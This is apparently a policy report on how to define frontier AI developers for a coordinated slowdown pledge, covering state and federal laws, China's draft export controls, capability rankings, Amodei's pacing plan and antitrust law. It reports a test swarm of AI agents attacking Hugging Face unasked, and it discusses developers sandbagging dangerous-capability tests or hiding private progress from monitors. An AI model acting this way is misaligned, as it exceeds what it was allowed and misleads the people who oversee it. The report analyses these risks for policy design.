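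Governor Gavin Newsom has proposed much heavier duties. His recommendations of 18 November 2026 would let the state order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. It isn't yet clear who would have to comply. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces baseline standards for "all AI developers", but Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a commentary that strongly supports the plan, describes them as standards for every large frontier company.

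The difference hardly matters while companies only have to publish a document, but it would matter a great deal if they had to pay for continuous outside evaluation, which a start-up may be unable to afford. Legislators will have to choose a definition, and they can introduce bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Wiblin expects an ordinary bill to take effect only in January 2028, unless two-thirds of both houses vote to make it urgent or the governor calls a special session.

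### New York and the federal proposals

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in 2025, covered developers that had spent $100 million or more on compute, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That could include a well-funded company with hardly any customers. The governor could still negotiate changes before she signed, and the paper leaves open whether the act would be brought closer to California's law. The spending figure is therefore evidence of what the legislature wanted, but it may not be the test companies face in January 2027.

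At the federal level, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, would cover a developer only if it passed both a compute test and a spending test. Under the blueprint, the regulator would also review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually adopt a definition based on capability.

| Rule | Test for the developer | Main duties | Start |
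|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, frontier developer | A model above 10^26 FLOP | Publish basic facts about models, report incidents, protect whistleblowers | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | The same, and over $500 million in yearly revenue with affiliates | Also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in 2025 | $100 million or more spent on compute | Follow a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours, release no model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | January 2027 |
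| ARI's blueprint | A model of at least 10^26 FLOP, and at least $100 million spent on training in the past year | Meet federal safety standards, accept government examinations, report on automated AI research | Proposal only |

According to ARI, three states have laws that require safety frameworks, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Congress is considering several measures. Under ARI's plan, a developer that complied with the federal rules would satisfy any state requirement that was no stricter, but states could still set stricter requirements.

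Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, has proposed it as a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). President Trump, by contrast, issued an order in December 2025 that discouraged state regulation of AI, but only Congress can override the state laws. Wiblin had heard in Washington that Congress was very unlikely to do so before the new Congress met, and he expected the new members to be reluctant too. This is weak evidence because he is an advocate reporting private conversations, but the state definitions will probably matter for some time.

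The Trump administration selects models regardless of company size. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) describes an order of 2 June that asks developers to show certain models to the government up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order is voluntary and covers models based on their skill at cyberattacks, which the government measures with a classified test. Later that month the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet, as Hashim reported. The test may identify dangerous models well, but developers can't use it to work out in advance whether the order will apply to them.

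### Little revenue, or a great deal from something else

Thinking Machines raised $2 billion in 2025. Suppose it spent $1.2 billion of that on research in a year, trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and earned $50 million from customers. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would cover it. ARI's test would too, if at least $100 million of the money went on training. California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework even if its model were the best in the world.

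The gap might close by itself, though with a delay, because a company with a leading model can usually find customers. The law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company whose revenue passed $500 million in February would stay in the lower tier until the following January. The billion-dollar test avoids some of this delay by counting planned spending, but the evidence for those plans comes mainly from the company itself.

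Xiaomi poses the opposite problem. A test of revenue alone would cover it because of its phone and car sales, even if it had never trained a language model, and would also cover banks, supermarkets and oil companies. California avoids this by applying the compute test first, and Ball and Ramakrishnan avoid it by counting only spending on AI.

California's $500 million revenue threshold also counts affiliates' revenue, so SpaceX's revenue from rockets and satellites has counted towards xAI's total since SpaceX bought xAI. This seems odd as a way to measure Grok's importance, but it makes more sense as a way to identify companies that can afford to comply, which is how the assembly committee justified the two tiers.

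A rich parent company also matters to a slowdown because it can fund expensive training without any income from AI. Xiaomi or SpaceX could do so for several years. Total revenue is a poor guide to whether a company wants to lead the field, but it gives some idea of whether the company could afford to try once the present leaders slowed down.

### Developers abroad

California's revenue threshold counts sales worldwide, so Alibaba's sales in China would count towards the $500 million, while a young company such as Moonshot might fall below it. Dollar figures are also a little misleading across borders because engineers and electricity cost less in some countries. A laboratory there can do the same research for less money and stay under a spending threshold that an American competitor would exceed.

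Outsiders would struggle to check these figures. A private company abroad may publish neither its revenue nor its research budget, and a California official has little chance of seeing its accounts.

The law's reach also depends on the state's power to enforce it. Wiblin notes that California can, within limits, regulate companies that do business there even if their headquarters are elsewhere. He also expects companies to argue in court that the state is reaching beyond its borders. A developer that does no business in California could still have users there if it publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download.

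Some proposals cover only local companies. A ballot measure that the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) reviewed in January would have created a state commission for "frontier AI companies", defined partly as companies that do substantial AI research in California. A laboratory in Paris or Beijing with no researchers in the state would not qualify, however good its models were.

A pledge isn't limited by jurisdiction, so its organisers can invite Moonshot on the same terms as OpenAI, and neither needs an office in California to sign. The organisers can also choose a spending test that suits a slowdown without considering whether a court would uphold it. But a developer that doesn't want an invitation could refuse to disclose its spending, and the organisers would then have to rely on outside estimates.

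A slowdown should reduce what signers spend on developing new models, so under a yearly spending test, a smaller signer could drop below the threshold and no longer count as a participant just because it kept its promise. The organisers could avoid this by drawing up the list of eligible companies when the pledge opens, adding any company that later passes the threshold, and never removing a company for cutting its spending.

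## Defining the frontier by rank in capability

A relative capability test counts a developer as frontier if its best model is within a set distance of the best model anywhere. It measures capability directly, while outsiders can only guess at capability from inputs such as training compute and spending. The standard rises as the field advances, so nobody has to keep updating a fixed threshold.

### Twelve months behind the best

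The best-known version comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit founded in 2023 that works on frontier AI safety and is funded by fees from its member companies. To decide who can join, the Forum counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The comparison can use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) or assessments of dangerous abilities. The Forum's *Our mission* explains that the group made the definition broad so that companies a little behind the best could contribute to its work.

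*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same test to decide which companies independent auditors should examine. It counts general-purpose AI as frontier if its performance on a broad range of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. The paper uses capability rather than computing power or money because capability is more closely related to risk, and it singles out the newest models because people understand new abilities least.

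Their definition covers both models and systems, where a system is a model plus the software around it, such as tools for browsing the web or running code. A company that greatly extends another company's model can therefore count as a frontier developer without training a large model itself. However, their auditing plan mostly concerns models whose parameters stay private. Pledge organisers who borrow the definition should drop that limit, since it would exclude many of the Chinese developers.

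Brundage and colleagues concede that tests based on inputs are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They also see a problem with any test that measures a system's lag behind the best in months. If capability scores stop rising, very few systems will be within a year of the best, and if scores rise quickly, a great many will.

They had technical developments in mind, but a deliberate slowdown would have the same effect. Suppose every leading developer stops improving its models for a year. Each company's best model would then be twelve months old. Under the Forum's wording, only the developer whose model outperformed all the others would stay on the list. The wording in *Frontier AI Auditing* would also keep any developer whose model equalled the best. A newcomer would not qualify until it had caught up with the paused leaders, so an invitation would reach it rather late.

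The remedy is the same as for a spending test: a developer that is on the list when the pledge opens stays on it.

### China's draft export controls

China's government has proposed a definition that combines a relative test with two absolute ones. On 16 October 2026 the ministries of Commerce and of Science and Technology published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of those that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) translates the key phrases. A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its parameters, source code and design, if the model meets any one of these tests:

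- It took at least 10^26 FLOP to train.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- Its capability is at a "global leading" level, which a note to the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

President Biden's order and SB 53 also use the 10^26 figure, and the Commerce ministry said it had referred to international practice. The threshold currently has no effect. Epoch AI estimates that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached it and that the largest training runs were at roughly 2 × 10^25.

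The parameter test has more effect because of how Chinese companies build models. They are short of computing power, so they often use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its parameters for any one token. A compute threshold understates the capability of such models. ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models above two trillion parameters: Moonshot's Kimi K3, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, and ERNIE 5.0, from the search company Baidu.

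However, a developer chooses how many parameters its model has and could stop just short of two trillion. That number may also become outdated quickly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes Biden's order as referring to models with "at least tens of billions of parameters". Three years later, The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that Alibaba was planning models with five to ten trillion parameters.

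The top-ten test is the vaguest of the three. The evaluations can come from mainstream testing organisations or large industrial platforms, Chinese or foreign. They can measure overall performance, specialised skills, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or something else. The draft names no ranking body, so a model might qualify by coming tenth in one narrow ranking.

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash shows how much depends on the list. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that it ranked first on OpenRouter's leaderboard of the most-used models, which Chinese state media treat as a sign of popularity abroad. It came sixth on LiveBench, a set of performance tests, with 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's model, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. On the Artificial Analysis index it scored only 32 in October, and the best model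 had 65 points there in late November, after a change of method. The same model was therefore the most popular in the world, almost level with the leaders, or a long way behind them. (The draft exempts technology that is already public, so in practice the question matters for DeepSeek's next models.)

Comments on the proposal closed on 15 November, but it had not become law by early December. *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), a 1 December note by the Korean law firm Yulchon, said the final scope was not yet settled. Two days later, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still called it a proposal. However, a requirement for companies to register exports of the listed technologies took effect immediately and lasts until the revised catalogue applies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures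 Tighten Restrictions* (2026) said it was unsettled which activities this requirement covers.

The controls might turn out to be mild. The ministry has promised automatic licences for publishing a model's parameters, and Colville thinks the priority is to monitor such releases. China already issues automatic licences for some goods, usually within ten working days. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models over the internet without a licence.

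Nothing in the draft would slow down training inside China. The ministry cited safety, including the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, while ChinaTalk puts the rule on frontier models among those that mainly protect intellectual property. The draft is still useful to anyone planning an international pledge, because it is a Chinese government text that defines leading models partly by their rank in the world. A model needs to meet only one of the draft's three criteria, so the definition tends to include too many models. California's heavier duties tend to cover too few developers, because they apply only to those that pass both the compute test and the revenue test.

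### Who passed in December 2026

Applying a 12-month test requires a single scale for models that may never have been evaluated on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* is one attempt. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that relates a model's place on the index to its expected score on that benchmark. It can then compare two models evaluated on different benchmarks through other models evaluated on both. Epoch AI calls an index value on its own "an abstract number", but the rate of progress gives it some meaning. Epoch AI calculated that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

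In early December 2026, the bar was the best score among models released by early December 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had the best score, at 153.4 in Epoch AI's table of models. If progress continued at 14 points a year, the best models of December 2026 should score about 167.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google easily meet the threshold. Each has released much newer flagship models, and Google's are successors to the model used to set the threshold.

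Judging whether the Chinese developers pass takes more inference. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch report that put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At the usual rate of progress, that lag equals seven or eight points, and the bar is about 14 points below the expected best. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so the gap is now wider, but Zhipu probably still passes. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash tied with GLM-5.3 on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the highest-scoring Chinese model on that index in November, so DeepSeek and Moonshot probably pass too.

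Tom's Hardware also places Meta above all the Chinese developers on that index. The evidence for xAI is a little older, from July, when Artificial Analysis counted Grok 4.5 among the models that had changed the trade-off between intelligence and cost. xAI has since released newer versions.

Thinking Machines is a close case. Its Inkling 2 Small scored 31 in November, a point below GLM-5.3's score in October. That would suggest Thinking Machines passes too, but the scores may not be comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its method during the autumn.

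Alibaba, Xiaomi and Mistral are also uncertain cases. Alibaba is the most likely of the three to pass, because it launched Qwen4-Max only in November and its previous flagship was already one of the largest Chinese models, though size is weak evidence of capability.

The bar is imprecise. A different table by Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99, with an uncertainty range from 151.54 to 158.38. The difference between the two tables would matter only for a model that fell between the two scores. The uncertainty range is a bigger problem, because its width of almost seven points amounts to six months of progress at the frontier, or half of the 12-month window. A developer near the bar could be counted or excluded because of measurement error alone.

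The twelve-month window is also somewhat arbitrary, and its length strongly affects which Chinese developers count. Qian notes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models months behind American ones. A twelve-month window includes several Chinese developers. A six-month window would probably exclude GLM-5.3 and, on some indexes, perhaps all five Chinese companies.

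### Twelve developers and four tests

The table applies the two compute thresholds, California's revenue threshold and the 12-month test to each developer. "Probably" marks an inference or a rough estimate, and "unclear" means the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The revenue threshold now matters in New York too, because amendments of March 2026 replaced the RAISE Act's $100 million compute-cost test with California's language, as Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

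| Developer | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue over $500 million | Within 12 months of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes, with SpaceX | Probably |
| Thinking Machines | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Mistral | Probably | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
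| Alibaba | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Moonshot | Unclear | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Zhipu | Probably | No | Unclear | Probably |
| Xiaomi | Unclear | No | Yes | Unclear |

The compute columns combine Epoch's estimates from 2025 with two later sources. Colville puts the compute OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra at 10^26. The five "No" entries are based on ChinaTalk's statement about models released by 20 October, so they could change if Alibaba's or Moonshot's November models turn out to have used much more training compute.

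OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pass, or probably pass, every test. Google and Meta are less clear cases only because there is no good public estimate of the compute used to train their latest models. Google has very likely passed 10^26, since it is competing for first place with companies that have. Meta probably has too, though this is a little less certain.

Whether the other seven developers qualify depends on the test. Mistral probably qualifies under the European compute threshold, but it is unclear whether it does under the other tests. A revenue test includes Xiaomi and Alibaba because of their other businesses. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu fail the 10^26 compute test but probably pass the 12-month test, so switching from the first to the second would probably add at least three Chinese companies.

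Choosing a technical definition can therefore settle a political question without anybody noticing. Organisers who copied California's definition because it is already law and looks neutral would exclude all Chinese companies from the pledge, whereas copying the Forum's definition would require them to invite several. People who agree on a definition should check which companies it covers before concluding that they agree on the pledge.

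Eighteen of the table's 48 entries are unclear. Those in the last column are the easiest to resolve, because anyone who can buy access to a model or download it can run the benchmarks. Finding out a company's training compute or revenue usually requires its cooperation. A capability test is therefore considerably more practical for a pledge, whose organisers can't demand documents.

### Benchmarks that wear out

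Epoch AI observes that most benchmarks become useless for ranking within one to three years because the best models all get nearly everything right. A composite index avoids this by adding harder tests while still using older tests to compare new models with earlier ones.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose the new tests, and the choice affects the ranking. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models fell slightly further behind when Artificial Analysis changed its method, partly because they did worse on an added measure of how often a model makes things up. That measure may be useful to customers, but it is less obviously relevant to whether a company could take the lead during a slowdown. A Chinese developer that dropped off the list because of such a change would have some reason to be suspicious.

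Epoch has also revised its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says the new version gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. These improvements matter because the bar in this test is so imprecise. But a revision can move a developer across the bar even when its models haven't changed, so a pledge would have to specify the edition of the index and the date on which the organisers consult it.

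A company that wants the prestige of a high rank can also game the tests by training its model on questions similar to those in the benchmarks. Keeping some questions secret helps, and Epoch's index already uses a private set from FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems. Brundage and colleagues would go further and let auditors choose their own measures, so that audits don't merely confirm results the company has selected.

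A company that wants to avoid obligations has the opposite incentive and might aim for a low score. On general benchmarks this would hurt sales, because customers compare the same scores when they choose a model to buy. The danger is greater with tests of harmful abilities, where a low score has no downside for the company and even makes it look responsible.

### A list that keeps changing

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for roughly a year from March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. A pledge limited to the makers of the top three models could therefore be out of date within about three months.

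A 12-month window is more stable, although individual models still drop out fairly quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came out on 6 November 2025 and scores 145.05 in Epoch AI's comparison of American and Chinese models. On 31 March 2026, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 144.63, had been out for a year, and the Kimi model still narrowly beat it. By 16 April, OpenAI's o3, with 147.06, had also been out for a year, and Kimi K2 Thinking no longer qualified, a little over five months after its release. To stay on the list, Moonshot needed to release a better model by then.

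The bar had risen by more than two points in about two weeks, and it would have done so even if no company had released anything in that time. The models that will set the bar over the next twelve months are already out, so anyone can look up where it will be. A developer still can't be sure how well its next model will score, but it knows the standard in advance, which partly answers the complaint that relative tests are unpredictable.

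Someone still has to maintain the list. Maldonado wants Congress to give this job to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. CAISI would consult the companies, write a definition based on the dangerous capabilities that frontier laws address, and update it regularly. She objects that a fixed threshold covers more and more models over time, and notes that European law already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those of the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues add that technically knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt companies that a rule covers by mistake.

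This is a good answer for an American law. A pledge that included Chinese companies would need a different body, since neither Chinese nor American companies would be likely to let the other country's government decide whether they qualified. The Frontier Model Forum has a suitable definition, but it depends on fees from companies it would have to judge. An independent research group that publishes its methods seems the best option. It would need an appeals procedure and funding that doesn't come from the signers.

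### What public rankings miss

Rankings cover only models that outsiders can use. Brundage and colleagues expect that developers might keep some dangerous systems for internal use or give them only to selected customers. Under the Forum's wording, an unreleased model can count as a frontier model, but only widely deployed models set the capability threshold.

Keeping some models secret rarely keeps a company off the list if it also sells models, because its public models usually qualify. But a developer that releases nothing until it has a very strong system would not appear in any ranking before then. Once a slowdown has begun, a signer could also keep improving a private model while its public scores stayed flat, and would appear from the rankings to be complying fully.

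Auditors with confidential access could detect this, at least in the companies that admitted them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) says there was no known outside testing of a Chinese system before its release. It also describes legal restrictions, such as China's requirement that companies store important data locally and American limits on access to sensitive technology. The organisers of a pledge that included China could therefore use public rankings to draw up the list of developers, but would need another way to check whether signers kept their promise.

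A ranking based on general benchmarks can also miss specialised models. A model trained on particular scientific data might do badly on those benchmarks and still have dangerous abilities in its field. Brundage and colleagues accept that their definition leaves such models out, and suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks. Meeting any one of them would be enough to qualify. The Forum's allowance for assessments of dangerous abilities helps a little, but it applies only to general-purpose models.

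This gap is serious for a safety law, and separate thresholds are probably the right solution. It matters less for a slowdown. The maker of a model that is good only at biology may well need regulating, but it is not about to overtake OpenAI or Anthropic in general capability. Inviting it would only let a conditional pledge collect more signatures without binding a serious competitor.

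## The case for starting with the leading American companies

Five American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, meet or probably meet every test of a frontier developer for which there is good public evidence. Many people who want a slowdown would start with these companies and deal with other developers later. Most of these people propose pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it.

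### The advantages of a short list

A slowdown has to include the few companies that set the pace. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and the others will find it hard to catch up. If he is right, a promise by those two to slow down would slow the top of the field immediately, and a promise by all five would also bind the American companies most likely to replace them.

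These companies are also easier to monitor than a worldwide group would be. They answer to the same federal government, and they have a little experience with opening their models to each other. OpenAI and Anthropic ran a joint safety evaluation in 2025, though only on models they had already released, as the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, noted in a comment to American competition regulators.

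A third advantage is that fewer companies have to agree. If each company had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given text, independently of the others, all five would accept it 59 per cent of the time. With twelve companies, that falls to 28 per cent. Real companies don't decide independently, since each is more likely to sign if its rivals do, and a conditional pledge doesn't need every signature. But somebody still has to write terms that most of the invited companies can accept, and that gets harder when the companies have different governments and different views about publishing their models.

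Finally, once a pledge is working, its members can invite more companies. After a year, a newcomer could see what the evaluators had asked for and whether the signers had kept their word. Appeals to everyone at once have a poor record. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on threats to human existence, called on all AI labs to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, and no lab paused. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that this was because no lab could be confident the others would follow. This supports a conditional pledge at least as much as a short list, because the letter gave the labs no way to make their promises depend on each other.

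### Amodei's three steps

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the best-known plan of this kind, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down now. First, AI has become much better at helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he believes this has drastically sped up progress since about the summer. Second, in July a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, though nobody had asked them to. Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a similar swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet.

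He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the faults researchers needed to study. Today's models do show them, and he believes an extra year or two of research before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would keep training models during that time, but they would spend long enough on each one to make it safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

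The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and training and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once, whatever its rivals did.
- **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei expects that parts of this will need government support, for legal reasons.
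- **Global coordination.** The United States and other democratic governments try to reach agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as this is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

One company can start embedding evaluators on its own, but democratic coordination needs several companies, and they don't all have to be American. Mistral, in France, would be eligible if it counted as a frontier company, but whether it does is unclear from the public evidence. In practice, the plan would therefore begin with the five large American developers. Chinese companies would join only in the global step, through their government.

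Amodei prefers a law to a pledge. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him calling regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method, because it covers those unwilling to cooperate. But laws take time, so he also wants companies to work on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

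Amodei doesn't want the democracies to slow down by more than their lead over China. If they do, he writes, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. He therefore wants to protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, guarding against the theft of models and preventing unauthorised distillation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), his November sequel, describes the global step as seeking coordination with China on AI safety while "holding the line on export controls".

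These parts of the plan don't fit together very well, because Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, while the estimates of the American lead that Tom's Hardware reported run from three to nine months. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, the democracies could not delay for that long by themselves without losing the lead. Export controls might lengthen the lead, and Chinese companies might slow down for reasons of their own. If neither happened, starting with American companies would achieve only part of what Amodei promises in the essay, and the rest would depend on an agreement with China.

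Anthropic had set a wider condition for a full pause. Felstead quotes a June essay in which the Anthropic Institute, part of the company, said that a meaningful pause would require labs "in multiple countries, agreeing to stop under the same conditions". The condition is wider partly because a company that stops loses its lead as fast as its rivals advance, while one that slows by a quarter loses it at a quarter of that speed. Starting with the American companies is therefore much easier to defend for a mild slowdown than for a full stop.

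### What the other companies promised

Three leaders of rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

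Altman was the only one of the three to promise anything specific. He said OpenAI would also give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

Musk's version would leave out much of what worries Amodei. A company that withholds its best model can still use it to build a better one, so recursive self-improvement could continue at full speed in private. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither Musk nor Altman had endorsed the full plan. That day's statements therefore promised evaluators access to two companies but did not limit how fast any company could develop AI.

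Governments were less welcoming. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, and Chinese state media described the essay as an attempt to hold back China's AI. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick.

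In November, Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. He still considered a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He also said Anthropic had taken steps towards following these principles.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

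Five of the signers are the American developers that do best on the usual tests, so the accord is quite a good list of frontier developers. The chip maker Nvidia also signed, which is harder to explain because the promises are about monitoring and auditing frontier models. The organisers either didn't want chip makers in general or didn't get them, since Lisa Su, who runs Nvidia's competitor AMD, attended the meeting but did not sign. Nvidia could help with a slowdown because it knows a good deal about who is buying chips for large training runs, but the accord gives it no such role.

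The heads of Microsoft and Palantir and the founder of Amazon also attended without signing. It is more surprising that Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, because the accord covers deploying frontier models as well as developing them, and both companies run cloud services through which customers use such models. Of the twelve developers this report follows, Thinking Machines, Mistral and the five Chinese companies did not sign.

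As with the Seoul list, Nvidia's presence would matter more if the organisers of a pacing pledge copied the accord's list of signers. Suppose the pledge took effect once 80 per cent of the six companies, meaning five, had signed. One of the five developers could stay out if Nvidia signed, but if Nvidia refused, as its chip sales give it reason to, any one of them could block the pledge.

The accord is one page long. Its signers promise four layers of control:

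- internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of models (whether they do what their developers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that somebody fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that oversees all this and receives the reports.

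The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord's statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The steps are voluntary for now, although Trump called the accord "morally binding".

None of the four layers is a promise to slow down. According to the text, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is nearly the opposite of a joint limit on speed. The companies have no common auditor or agreed testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted, so each can choose an evaluator and a standard that suit it. Trump's order on the new terminology also gave the government 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of super intelligence, but that definition would not by itself determine which companies have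 duties.

Anthropic has done the most visible work since then. Amodei reported in November that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, and The American Conservative reports that the company hired the consulting firm Accenture for this purpose, at $1 billion over five years. But Anthropic had promised embedded evaluators before anyone signed the accord, so this is weak evidence that the accord changed anything. The accord's requirement for an external auditor is also weaker than Amodei's proposal, because the auditor need not have continuing access to a company's training.

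### A request from state legislators

Nine days before Amodei's essay, five state legislators asked for something closer to a pacing pledge. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to set up a Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework immediately. The companies would negotiate it among themselves, and third parties could verify it. Two of the signers are legislators in New York, two in Illinois and one, Scott Wiener, in California.

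The statement is addressed to "all frontier AI laboratories", without restriction by country, although the definition in Wiener's own law would probably exclude Chinese laboratories.

Bores and colleagues thought AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act, and that the companies had the expertise and the moral duty to act sooner. They did not see a pledge as a replacement for legislation. But American companies may not be allowed to negotiate such a pledge.

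### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law protects competition and treats agreements between direct competitors most strictly. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, explains why a joint pause might violate it.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that slows down on its own does not violate it. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, without considering any justification.

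In *NCAA v. Board of Regents*, the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn price-fixing and agreements to limit output without further inquiry because such agreements are so likely to harm competition. A joint pause is an agreement among competitors not to develop or release products for a time. A court could easily see that as a limit on output, and the companies would then lose however good their reasons were.

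AI companies that agreed to slow down together might also lose under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, so the engineers could not argue that competition itself was too dangerous in their profession. The AI companies would have to make a very similar argument.

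Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause that began only after a model failed a test, because the risks from AI could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who have no dealings with the companies. But many company lawyers would advise against signing even if they expected to win, because the company could face years of litigation, class actions, damages of three times the loss, and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who can sue when federal officials choose not to.

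His analysis concerns pauses, but pacing has much the same problem. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's note from October, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a way to restrict output or slow innovation. It also identifies other legal risks, including disputes over trade secrets and directors' duties to their company.

### How the design of a pause changes the risk

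*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out the most detailed scheme for a joint pause. Under this scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers are notified so that they can pause work on similar models. Researchers then study the capability and look for ways to reduce its danger, and work resumes once the models meet set safety thresholds.

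The paper describes four versions, and Felstead's analysis suggests a very different legal risk for each:

| Version | How a pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
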